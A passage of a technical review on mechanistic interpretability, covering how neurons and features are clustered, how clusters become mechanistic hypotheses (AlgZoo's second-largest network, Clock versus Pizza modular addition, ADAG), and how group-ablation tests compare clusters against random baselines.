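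Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to have separable clusters. Before training, they divided a layer's neurons into four equal blocks, an arbitrary number, and rewarded the network for keeping its weight inside the blocks. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate blocks. On CIFAR-10, they found a circuit for each class by repeatedly deleting connections that did not contribute to classifying it. The circuits in ordinary networks had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in networks with separate blocks. The connections between blocks made up only 0.37% of the network's parameters, too few to explain the difference, so training must have rearranged the circuits more widely.

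However, the separate blocks were no more specialised in particular tasks than blocks in ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 networks, some blocks of both kinds were responsible for particular classes. In a small Gemma model that Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned on chemistry questions, blocks hardly specialised with either kind of training, and the model with separate blocks performed worse. GPT-2 with separate blocks in one layer failed on 80% of text samples when only one of those blocks was active. Blocks that are unconnected within one layer can still depend on one another, because later layers combine their outputs.

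### Shared inputs and shared effects

Suppose two neurons in a language model respond to the word "bank", but one promotes words about money and the other promotes words about rivers. A third neuron responds to "invoice" and also promotes words about money. Grouping the neurons by what activates them puts the two "bank" neurons together, while grouping them by their effects puts together the two that promote words about money.

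Lange and colleagues tested how often this kind of disagreement arises. They analysed 249 small networks that recognised handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and clustered every layer by maximising Q. Their two upstream measures, which reflect what drives a pair of neurons, are the covariance of the neurons' activations and the similarity of their gradients with respect to the input pixels. Their two downstream measures, which reflect the pair's effects, are the similarity of the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to each neuron and the second derivative of the loss with respect to both neurons. For small changes, this second derivative determines I(i,j), so it is the closest of the four to interaction as measured by ablation. All four use absolute values, and they computed each with and without normalisation.

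The two upstream measures usually produced similar clusters, as did the two downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusters agreed little, although the researchers had expected all the measures to agree. Untrained networks showed the same division, and training reduced it only slightly. The networks were tiny, and the researchers note that the handwritten-digit task may not have a meaningful modular solution, so the disagreement could be smaller on tasks with clearer parts.

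Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularisation but barely changed the number of clusters. They concluded that neurons within each cluster had become near-copies, so that one could take over when dropout switched another off. If so, a high Q may indicate redundancy within clusters without a clear division of labour between clusters. They suggest that this may explain why dropout also made weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments.

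Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found much better agreement between two other clusterings. They used spectral clustering to group about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, in two ways. One clustering grouped features active in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents, and the other grouped features with similar directions.

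They tried five measures of co-occurrence, which differ mainly in how they treat rare features. Suppose two features are each active in 1% of blocks and never in the same one. The simple matching coefficient, the share of blocks in which both are active or both are inactive, is 98%. The Jaccard similarity, which counts only blocks where at least one is active, is 0. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables, is about −0.01. Phi gave the clusters that best matched the directions, but all five measures found a group of features for code and mathematics. With three clusters, phi also separated short messages and dialogue from scientific papers.

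The agreement between the phi clusters and the directions was 954 standard deviations above its level with shuffled labels. As with the shuffled networks, this shows that the agreement is not due to chance, but it doesn't show how strong the agreement is, because with 16,000 features even weak agreement can be many standard deviations above chance. The two clusterings are also not independent. A feature tends to be active when the layer's activations point along its direction, so features with similar directions should often be active together.

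A block of 256 tokens is a few paragraphs long, so features can share a cluster because they occur in the same type of document. Among the nine features that Bhalla and colleagues compared, conditional co-activation separated specific concepts, but similarity of direction did not. The two measures may therefore produce similar clusters for broad topics but different ones for narrower concepts.

A mechanistic hypothesis has to explain what activates each unit, what the unit affects and which other units it needs. Clusters based on co-activation provide evidence about what activates the units, but the results of Lange and colleagues suggest that these clusters are a poor guide to what the units affect. Li and colleagues can identify the documents that activate their code and mathematics features, but their clusters do not show that the model uses those features together. When two clusterings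 disagree, both can be correct, because they group the units by different properties.

Clustering units by their inputs or by their immediate effects may separate units that belong to one mechanism. In the IOI circuit, induction heads and S-inhibition heads differ in both respects, but they belong together because the S-inhibition heads depend on the induction heads, a connection that joint ablation shows.

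## Turning a cluster into a mechanistic hypothesis

A cluster is a list of units. A mechanistic hypothesis adds each unit's role, the dependencies between units, and the inputs on which the explanation should hold. In the IOI circuit, the cluster consists of 26 attention heads. The hypothesis is that, on prompts where one of two names occurs twice, the heads that detect the repeated name pass information to the S-inhibition heads, which pass information to the name movers.

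Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a unit's causal relevance from its causal role. A unit is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, which an ablation can show. Its causal role is the operation it performs, which an ablation alone rarely establishes. In their example, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' singing, but birds with a permanent lesion there recover. The immediate effect came partly from the disruption of connected regions, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

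Hu and colleagues also distinguish the roles from their organisation, meaning how the roles depend on one another. When mice have to wait before moving, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the coming movement. After experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity quickly recovered. After they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either half can maintain the plan, and one can restore it in the other. Recordings alone would have fit two independent copies equally well.

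Interaction scores also do not determine how units work together. Suppose that ablating P, Q or both lowers performance by the same 10 points, so that I(P,Q) = −10. P may feed Q, or a later unit may respond only when both are active. Both arrangements would produce these results, but ablating P changes Q's activation only if P feeds Q. Other clusters have no joint mechanism, because their units only share a driver or cancel one another out.

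The range of inputs a hypothesis covers determines what would count against it. The 12-neuron groups that Yavuz studied had strong effects on their own question, however he phrased it, and weak effects on other questions. Such a group could support the claim that certain neurons help the model recall the main character of *The Lion King*, but not the claim that they identify main characters in general. The general claim would be false if the group had no effect on a question about another film.

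### Five neurons in a network of sixteen

The best small example of a worked-out hypothesis comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, published in January 2026. One of these networks reads ten numbers in turn and has to give the position of the second-largest. It is a recurrent network, so it applies the same weights at every step and carries the activations of its 16 neurons over to the next:

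h_new = ReLU(W_hh h_old + W_hi x)

Here x is the current number and h holds the activations, which start at zero. W_hh contains 256 weights and W_hi contains 16. After the last number, another 160 weights turn the activations into a score for each of the ten positions, for a total of 432 parameters. The network is right 95.3% of the time on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.

ARC first rescaled the neurons, which leaves the network's output unchanged, and then looked for small groups with no strong input from other neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. With their weights rounded, they follow these rules:

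n2_new = ReLU(n2 + n4)
n4_new = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

Let M be the sum n2 + n4 before the new number arrives. ReLU never gives a negative result, so M is at least zero and n2_new is simply M. The new sum is therefore

M + ReLU(x − M) = max(M, x)

because the ReLU adds the amount by which x exceeds M, or nothing if x is smaller. The sum starts at zero, so after every step it equals the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

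Three more neurons build on this pair. Neurons 6 and 7 take their inputs from neurons 2 and 4 and from the current number:

n6_new = ReLU(n2 − x)
n7_new = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

By the same reasoning, neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 uses only neuron 2, which is one step behind, so it holds the maximum of all the numbers except the second-latest, again minus the latest number. Neuron 1 combines all four:

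n1_new = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

The same number is subtracted in both n6 and n7, so it cancels in n6 − n7, which is therefore the change in the maximum from leaving out one number. Adding this to the running maximum, n2 + n4, gives the maximum without that number. By the time neuron 1 has received the next input, the omitted number is the third-latest. Neuron 1 therefore holds the maximum of all the numbers except the third-latest, with the latest number subtracted from that maximum.

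For the inputs 3, 1, 5 and 4, the rules give these activations:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neurons 2 + 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 2 and 4 sum to 3, 3, 5 and 5, which is the running maximum. Neuron 6 stays at zero on this sequence, but if the last input were 2 instead of 4, neuron 6 would be 1 and neuron 7 would be 3. Adding the 2 back to each gives 3, the maximum without the second-latest number, and 5, the maximum with it. The second-latest number must therefore be the largest and 3 the second-largest, which is why maxima that leave out one number are useful for the task.

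Unlike a list of the five neurons, the account gives each neuron a role and specifies the direction of dependence, since neurons 2 and 4 feed the other three but receive almost no input from them. It also shows where the mechanism fails. If all the numbers so far are negative, the sum of neurons 2 and 4 stays at zero. So when at most one of the ten numbers is positive, as in about 1% of random sequences, leaving out the largest gives zero instead of the second-largest.

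The account also implies specific ablation results. Zeroing neuron 4 at every step leaves neuron 2 with no input, so the sum stays at zero. Zeroing neuron 2 instead leaves the pair with no lasting memory, and the sum on the same four inputs is 3, 0, 5 and 0. Zeroing both has the same effect as zeroing neuron 4 alone, so the interaction between them is negative if zeroing neuron 2 alone does any damage. But a negative interaction would not have revealed that neuron 2 stores the maximum and neuron 4 updates it.

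### The other eleven neurons

ARC could not extend this account to the whole network. Most of the other eleven neurons have many substantial connections, so their rules don't reduce to a few terms. Rounding the weights also makes the rules above only approximate, and the errors become more serious for neurons that build on others.

ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten maxima, each leaving out a different number. It has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. This shows that such maxima are enough to do the task well, but not that the trained network uses them. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the handmade one.

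ARC's standard for a complete explanation is also unusually strict. It wants to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, at least as precisely as testing on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. ARC managed this for a network with two neurons and 10 parameters that takes only two numbers as input. The analysis predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. For the 432-parameter network, identifying five clear roles is not yet enough to estimate accuracy.

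Readers who took up the challenge have informally described more of the network. One found that almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy, so the eleven unexplained neurons contribute too. They also reported that the network was always right when every input except the two largest was zero, and that it seemed to encode the answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. Another analysis treats all 16 activations as one point that moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert its place on the spiral into a position in the sequence. This describes the neurons as a whole instead of giving each one a role, which may suit the densely connected neurons better. But the analysis started from observed activations, and ARC asked for the patterns to be derived from the weights.

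### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Working out a neuron's role from its weights is much harder in a language model, where each neuron has thousands of inputs. Researchers often start with an attribution graph, which describes the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the neurons or features that contributed most to the output, and the likely next tokens. Each edge has a weight, usually calculated from gradients, that estimates how much one node contributed to another. A graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group them into named "supernodes".

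Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the grouping and the naming, mainly for MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each neuron and prompt, they calculate an "attribution profile" with two parts. The input attribution estimates how much each token i contributed to the neuron's activation m, and the output contribution estimates how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token j:

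input attribution = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i
output contribution = m · ∂(logit j)/∂m

Here x_i is the vector that represents token i, and the gradients come from a linear approximation of the model on that prompt. The profile therefore combines what drives a neuron with what the neuron affects. In experiments by Lange and colleagues, clustering by one gave different clusters from clustering by the other.

To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates how similar their input attributions are (a) and how similar their output contributions are (b). It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). For the two "bank" neurons described earlier, which share a trigger but promote different words, a might be 0.9 and b 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If two neurons have opposite effects, their score is zero. ADAG averages this score over all prompts on which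 both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering. The researcher chooses the number of clusters.

Language models then write descriptions of each cluster's average profile. Other models predict the profile from a description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles.

On questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, ADAG put practically no two neurons with entirely opposite effects in the same cluster, as its designers intended. Under ordinary k-means, 10.3% of pairs in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects. ADAG's result is partly built into the method, which gives such pairs a similarity of zero. The clusters are not well separated, however. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means that units are much closer to their own cluster than to any other and a score near 0 means that clusters overlap.

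Arora and colleagues also compared automatic descriptions with a human expert's descriptions of eight hand-made groups. Average scores were almost the same for inputs (0.77 against 0.78), and the automatic descriptions scored higher for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, each automatic description had been chosen as the best of 20 attempts by the same scoring method.

### What the labels leave open

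When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the intact model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. On a similar question whose answer is Sacramento, zeroing the same cluster made it answer "California". Of the 25 clusters for which Arora and colleagues report results on the Dallas question, 22 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 3 percentage points when zeroed.

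These results fit the explanation that the model first recalls the state and then its capital, but they don't show what the "capital city first token" cluster does. It might retrieve the state's capital, or it might only signal that the question asks for a capital, while other neurons retrieve it. The cluster's input description, variations of the word "capital", fits the second reading at least as well. In either case, removing the cluster could lead the model to answer with the state.

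A second experiment used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In it, the user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in a hurry. Arora and colleagues clustered neurons using about 150 versions of the prompt. They then zeroed or doubled five clusters and had a language model judge 50 answers for each change. The unaltered model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers.

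| Cluster label | Neurons | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters behave as their labels suggest, but zeroing the other two had the opposite of the expected effect. Zeroing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and zeroing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate. Across versions of the prompt, the contributions of both clusters still correlate with harmful answers in the direction their labels suggest (−0.57 and +0.24). The labels therefore fit the prompts on which the clusters matter more, but not their effect on the answer.

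Zeroing "pills safety redirect" also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so part of its effect may be general disruption. The labels are also unstable. In the paper's text, Arora and colleagues call the "urgent medication reminders" cluster "medical pronouns", and they suspect that it is responsible for following instructions in general.

### Letting a language model do the grouping

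Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They work with Gemma-2-2B and features from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. The language model GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges groups with the same meaning and drops irrelevant ones. Annotating a graph this way costs about 3 to 60 cents, depending on its size, while annotating one by hand can take one to two hours.

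Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. The model succeeded 80.8% of the time when the pipeline grouped the 50 most influential features, which gave groups of roughly the same size as the human ones. It succeeded 66.6% of the time with human groups and 22.1% with random groups. In the other test, the model had to pick the five of ten texts that activated features in the group. It scored 81.7% with automatic groups and 81.8% with human ones.

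The first test favours the pipeline because it matches descriptions with descriptions, and the pipeline formed its groups from descriptions. The second test depends more on how the features behave, and the pipeline has no advantage there. Both tests measure whether the members of a group share a theme, not whether they work together.

The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, in 97 of 100 two-step questions about the capitals of states and countries. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. But the pipeline ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the connections between features, so it names parts of a mechanism without showing how they are organised. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

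In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) also aim to find features with similar meanings. They take the contexts that most strongly activate each of two features and calculate how far one set would have to move to coincide with the other. This can match features from distant layers, but it does not directly measure what the features affect.

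Patel and colleagues present their method as a source of hypotheses and also used it to search for interesting cases. They annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had another model select ten, and found two worth discussing. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Several active groups concern rivers, although the text hasn't mentioned water, and one continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model is planning ahead. But the grouping would be the same if the river features simply promoted "Fork" because the word often occurs in the names of rivers, without representing the words that come after it.

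### Clock and Pizza

Several mechanisms can fit a cluster even when researchers know the task exactly and understand what the units represent. Modular addition is the best-known case. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of these networks placed the numbers around several circles. On each circle, number t has the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is the circle's frequency. Neurons with the same main frequency form a natural cluster, and at least two algorithms fit the hypothesis that each cluster adds the numbers on its circle.

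The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network that stores points instead of angles has to multiply their coordinates to do this:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Attention can supply the multiplication, because it multiplies activations by proportions that themselves depend on the input.

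The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, at 0.26 of the distance from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 o'clock, lies at 195° and at 0.97 of that distance. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides, and doubling either angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The network can approximate the doubling without multiplication, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

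This method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. On a clock face, it cannot distinguish 10 + 4 from 11 + 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network uses several circles, which compensates for this because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not on another. One Pizza network answered 32.8% of problems correctly with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

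The two algorithms give slightly different scores to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock score for the right answer is always 1, while the Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues used this to define a measure called distance irrelevance. For each value of a − b, they calculated how much the right answer's logit varied among the pairs with that difference. They then averaged these results and divided by the variation over all pairs. The measure is near 0 when a − b largely determines the logit, as in Pizza, and near 1 when a − b hardly matters.

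Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two input vectors. Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so changing either has the same effect and the measure is close to 1. In Clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the measure is lower.

Zhong and colleagues illustrated the measures with two networks. A transformer with fixed attention proportions had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, which indicates Pizza. A standard transformer scored 0.33 and 0.85, which indicates Clock. In the first network, they also kept one circle at a time and compared the logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. If they had tested only the Clock formula, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for it.

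Gradually varying the strength of attention moved the networks from Pizza to Clock, with some in between. A network may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others, so a single label for the whole network could be wrong. Many networks used neither, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on circles.

### Whether they are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by main frequency and studied each cluster as a whole. Before the ReLU, a typical neuron computes roughly

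cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ between neurons. If φ and ψ are equal, this can be written as

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Every neuron in the cluster then receives a mixture of these two numbers, so the cluster represents the midpoint that Pizza uses. If the two shifts are unrelated, the cluster represents a and b separately and needs four numbers.

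The shifts were nearly equal in both kinds of transformer. In a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in a cluster, just as in a Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analysed 703 trained networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The results for transformers with fixed and with standard attention were very similar, about 0.02 apart on a standard measure of distance, compared with about 0.10 between the fixed-attention transformers and a simple network without attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

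*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper, had already described both networks in the same terms. Each cluster narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number for a frequency of 15. Together, clusters with different intervals single out one answer. The two papers share some authors, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

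The evidence that both networks feed midpoints into their neurons is strong, but it concerns only one stage of the computation. Zhong and colleagues measured the outputs and their gradients and found that the two networks they compared differed considerably in both. The Clock network may therefore start from the same midpoints as Pizza but produce answers whose scores depend much less on the distance between a and b, in which case neither original description fits it completely.

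Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. Both networks fit the claim that each cluster narrows down the answer and the clusters then combine. A claim about how a cluster combines a and b has to account for the difference between the two networks' outputs. Choosing between rival versions of that claim requires an intervention for which they predict different results. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level of description that stays the same across networks. For modular addition, that level may be the division of labour between clusters, with the arithmetic inside each cluster varying between networks.

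## Testing whether a cluster matters to the output

A cluster can be statistically clear without affecting what the network does, so researchers need to know whether the output depends on the cluster before choosing between rival accounts of its mechanism. In the group-ablation test, they predict that performance will get worse, ablate the whole cluster, and compare the damage with the damage from ablating random groups of the same size in the same layers.

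Researchers predict the effect of removing a cluster before they test it, because almost any result can seem to fit the cluster afterwards. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, count the lack of concrete null and alternative outcomes among the main obstacles in the field. In this test, the null outcome is that removing the cluster harms performance no more than removing random groups of units, and the alternative is that it does more harm. If performance improves, the prediction was wrong.

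The random groups are necessary because ablating almost any heads in an early layer can greatly reduce accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gives an example from OLMo 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. The model correctly continued sequences such as the days of the week 80.5% of the time. Ablating five selected heads in layer 0, its first layer, reduced accuracy to zero. But ablating five other randomly chosen heads from that layer reduced it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1 over ten draws. Only 23 of the 80.5 points are therefore specific to the selected heads.

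### Lesions in image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues used this kind of test on clusters of neurons in image classifiers. The work is also the chapter "Importance and Coherence" in Daniel Filan's dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024). They built one graph from the absolute values of the weights, as in Filan's earlier work on clusterability, and another from correlations between activations. They then used spectral clustering to divide each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet.

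The test splits each cluster by layer, ablates one piece at a time (a "lesion"), and compares the damage with that from ablating each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If a piece differs from the random groups only by chance, ablating it has a 1 in 20 probability of doing more damage than ablating any of them.

To combine the results for a network, Hod and colleagues turned each piece's rank into a number p, from 0.025 for the most damaging of the 20 groups to 0.975 for the least damaging, and averaged −ln p. Chance alone gives an average of 0.98, and a higher value means that unusually many pieces rank near the top. But the average can be well above chance even when many pieces are unusually unimportant. If half the pieces do more damage than all their random groups and half do less than all of them, the average is (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86. They therefore also compared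 the average damage.

Their clusters were important more often than chance predicts, but were not always more important on average than random groups. Filan likewise concludes that clustering finds important groups, but not every group it finds is important.

The test can miss clusters that matter. Hod and colleagues derived it from an idealised network in which every subtask is necessary and only one group of neurons performs it. If two groups can perform the same subtask, ablating only one of them may do little damage. Hod and colleagues also split clusters by layer, so they never ablated the whole of a mechanism that spans several layers.

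### Three readings of a co-active cluster

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applied the test to attention heads in language models, under the name "closure". The study distinguishes three reasons why heads might be active on the same inputs:

- The heads form a circuit and jointly perform a function that the output needs. Ablating them should do more damage than ablating random heads.
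- The heads share a driver, such as a type of input to which they all respond, but their contribution is marginal or redundant. Ablating them should do about as much damage as ablating random heads.
- The heads all add a similar signal, and the rest of the network compensates for it. Ablating them should do little damage and may even help.

Ablating heads can also improve the output. In his work on pattern selectivity, Xu gave Pythia 1B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, prompts of the form "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Ablating five heads that attended to the cities raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%, while ablating random heads in the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Ablating any one of the five alone also raised accuracy. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) similarly sorts individual heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant.

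Removing a real circuit that has a backup may damage the output no more than removing random heads. The same may be true of removing heads that are correlated only because the same upstream component drives them, so the amount of damage does not always distinguish the two cases.

### From attention patterns to clusters

Xu studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The first two are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of 64 smaller networks called experts. A router selects eight experts per layer for each token, so the model uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time.

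The tests use two sets of 2,000 examples. One set is synthetic and tests induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Each example is mostly filler, with a random pair of tokens A B in the middle and another A at the end, after which the model should predict B. The other set uses positions in natural text where the next token has appeared earlier in the text.

For each example, Xu looked at the position where the model makes its prediction and recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any one token. A head that puts 90% of its attention on one token scores 0.9, while a head that spreads it evenly over 20 tokens scores 0.05. The score measures how focused a head is, regardless of which token it attends to.

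Xu then counted a head as active on the examples where its score was above its own median. Every head is therefore active on half the examples, so two heads cannot seem related just because both are usually focused. Xu next fit an Ising model to these on/off values and applied spectral clustering to the absolute values of the couplings, adapting the method that Bhalla and colleagues used for sparse-autoencoder features. Xu tried 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 clusters.

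*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) had labelled heads by what they attend to, such as the first, previous or current token, if their attention to that target was at least 30 times a uniform baseline. The closure study used the number of clusters that best matched these labels. It then picked one cluster to ablate, favouring clusters whose labelled heads shared a label, whose internal couplings were much stronger than their external ones, and whose size was within a set range.

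Xu zeroed the outputs of all heads in the chosen cluster, then did the same for five random groups of equal size. The study reports three metrics: accuracy, the target logit (the logit of the correct token), and the loss (the negative natural log of that token's probability). For a cluster to pass, zeroing it had to raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the target logit, and at least one metric had to fall clearly outside the range of the random groups.

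### The five results

The table gives the average change in each test. The OLMoE cluster came from a subset of the natural-text examples, so the table lists its results separately for that subset and for the rest.

| Test | Heads | Layers | Loss, cluster | Loss, random groups | Target logit, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, natural | 10 | 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 |
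| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | 7 layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 |
| OLMoE, natural: subset | 22 | 8 layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural: rest | 22 | 8 layers | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | +0.24 |

Xu counts the four dense tests as passes, one of them weak, and the OLMoE test as a failure.

OLMo on natural text is the clearest pass. Ablating the ten heads raised the loss by 1.44 nats, which means the probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 4 on (geometric) average. The target logit fell from 11.44 to 6.56, and accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. Ablating any of the five random groups instead slightly lowered the loss.

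In Pythia on natural text, the target logit fell from 12.19 to 9.19 while the loss hardly changed. Xu suggests that later layers reconstruct much of what the cluster contributed, so that the overall output stays nearly intact. But the numbers don't require this explanation. The loss for one example is

loss = ln(Σ exp(logit of each token)) − target logit

If the target logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the log-sum-exp of the logits must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of competing tokens therefore fell by roughly as much as the target's. Shifting all logits equally doesn't change the predictions, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 0 and −2. The log-probability is minus the loss, so it fell by only 0.05, not by 3.00 as the paper states.

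The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that this cluster matters. Xu recommends the target logit as the main metric because it varied least between tests, but the logit difference between the right token and a competitor would be safer because any shift that affects both logits equally cancels out. The logit difference can also reveal effects that accuracy misses. When Xu ablated five heads in OLMoE on the IOI task, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95, with almost no change in accuracy.

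### Damage to a function that barely works

The synthetic OLMo cluster has the clearest structure in the study. It consists of five heads in layer 0, all labelled as attending to the current token, and they are coupled 5.8 times as strongly to one another as to other heads. But the intact model was right on only 20 of 2,000 examples (1%), and it was right on five after the ablation.

The intact model's average loss was 9.47. The random tokens came from a pool of 9,900, so guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of ln 9,900, or 9.20. The model therefore did worse than uniform guessing even before the ablation. The ablation raised the loss to 11.33, but this large increase provides little evidence about a working induction mechanism.

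Xu also notes that removing the five heads raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in the layer (1.85 against 1.78), and infers that the other 11 contribute almost nothing or duplicate the five. They are unlikely to contribute almost nothing, since removing random groups of five from those 11 raised the loss by 0.60 on average. Their contribution may instead depend on the cluster, so that removing them as well has little further effect.

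Ablating these same five heads also reduced OLMo's accuracy on days of the week and similar sequences to zero. The heads seem to matter to very different tasks, probably because they do basic processing of the input on which most later computation depends. Comparisons with random groups from the same layer cannot rule out such a general role, so researchers also have to measure damage on other tasks. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) ranks each head by the damage its ablation does to the target task minus the largest damage it does to any other task.

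Xu's experiments give a better example of specific damage. They used a 51-million-parameter model that was trained on simple stories and also had to recall a secret code from earlier in the text. Ablating four heads in layer 0 reduced recall accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while ablating four others in the same layer left it at 84.7%. Ablating the first four raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82, whereas ablating all 16 heads in the layer raised it to 3.96. Xu found the four heads by how varied their outputs became during training, not by clustering. The accuracy drops from ablating each head separately add up to 36.6 percentage points, but ablating all four together reduces accuracy by 69.2 points, so the heads are partly redundant.

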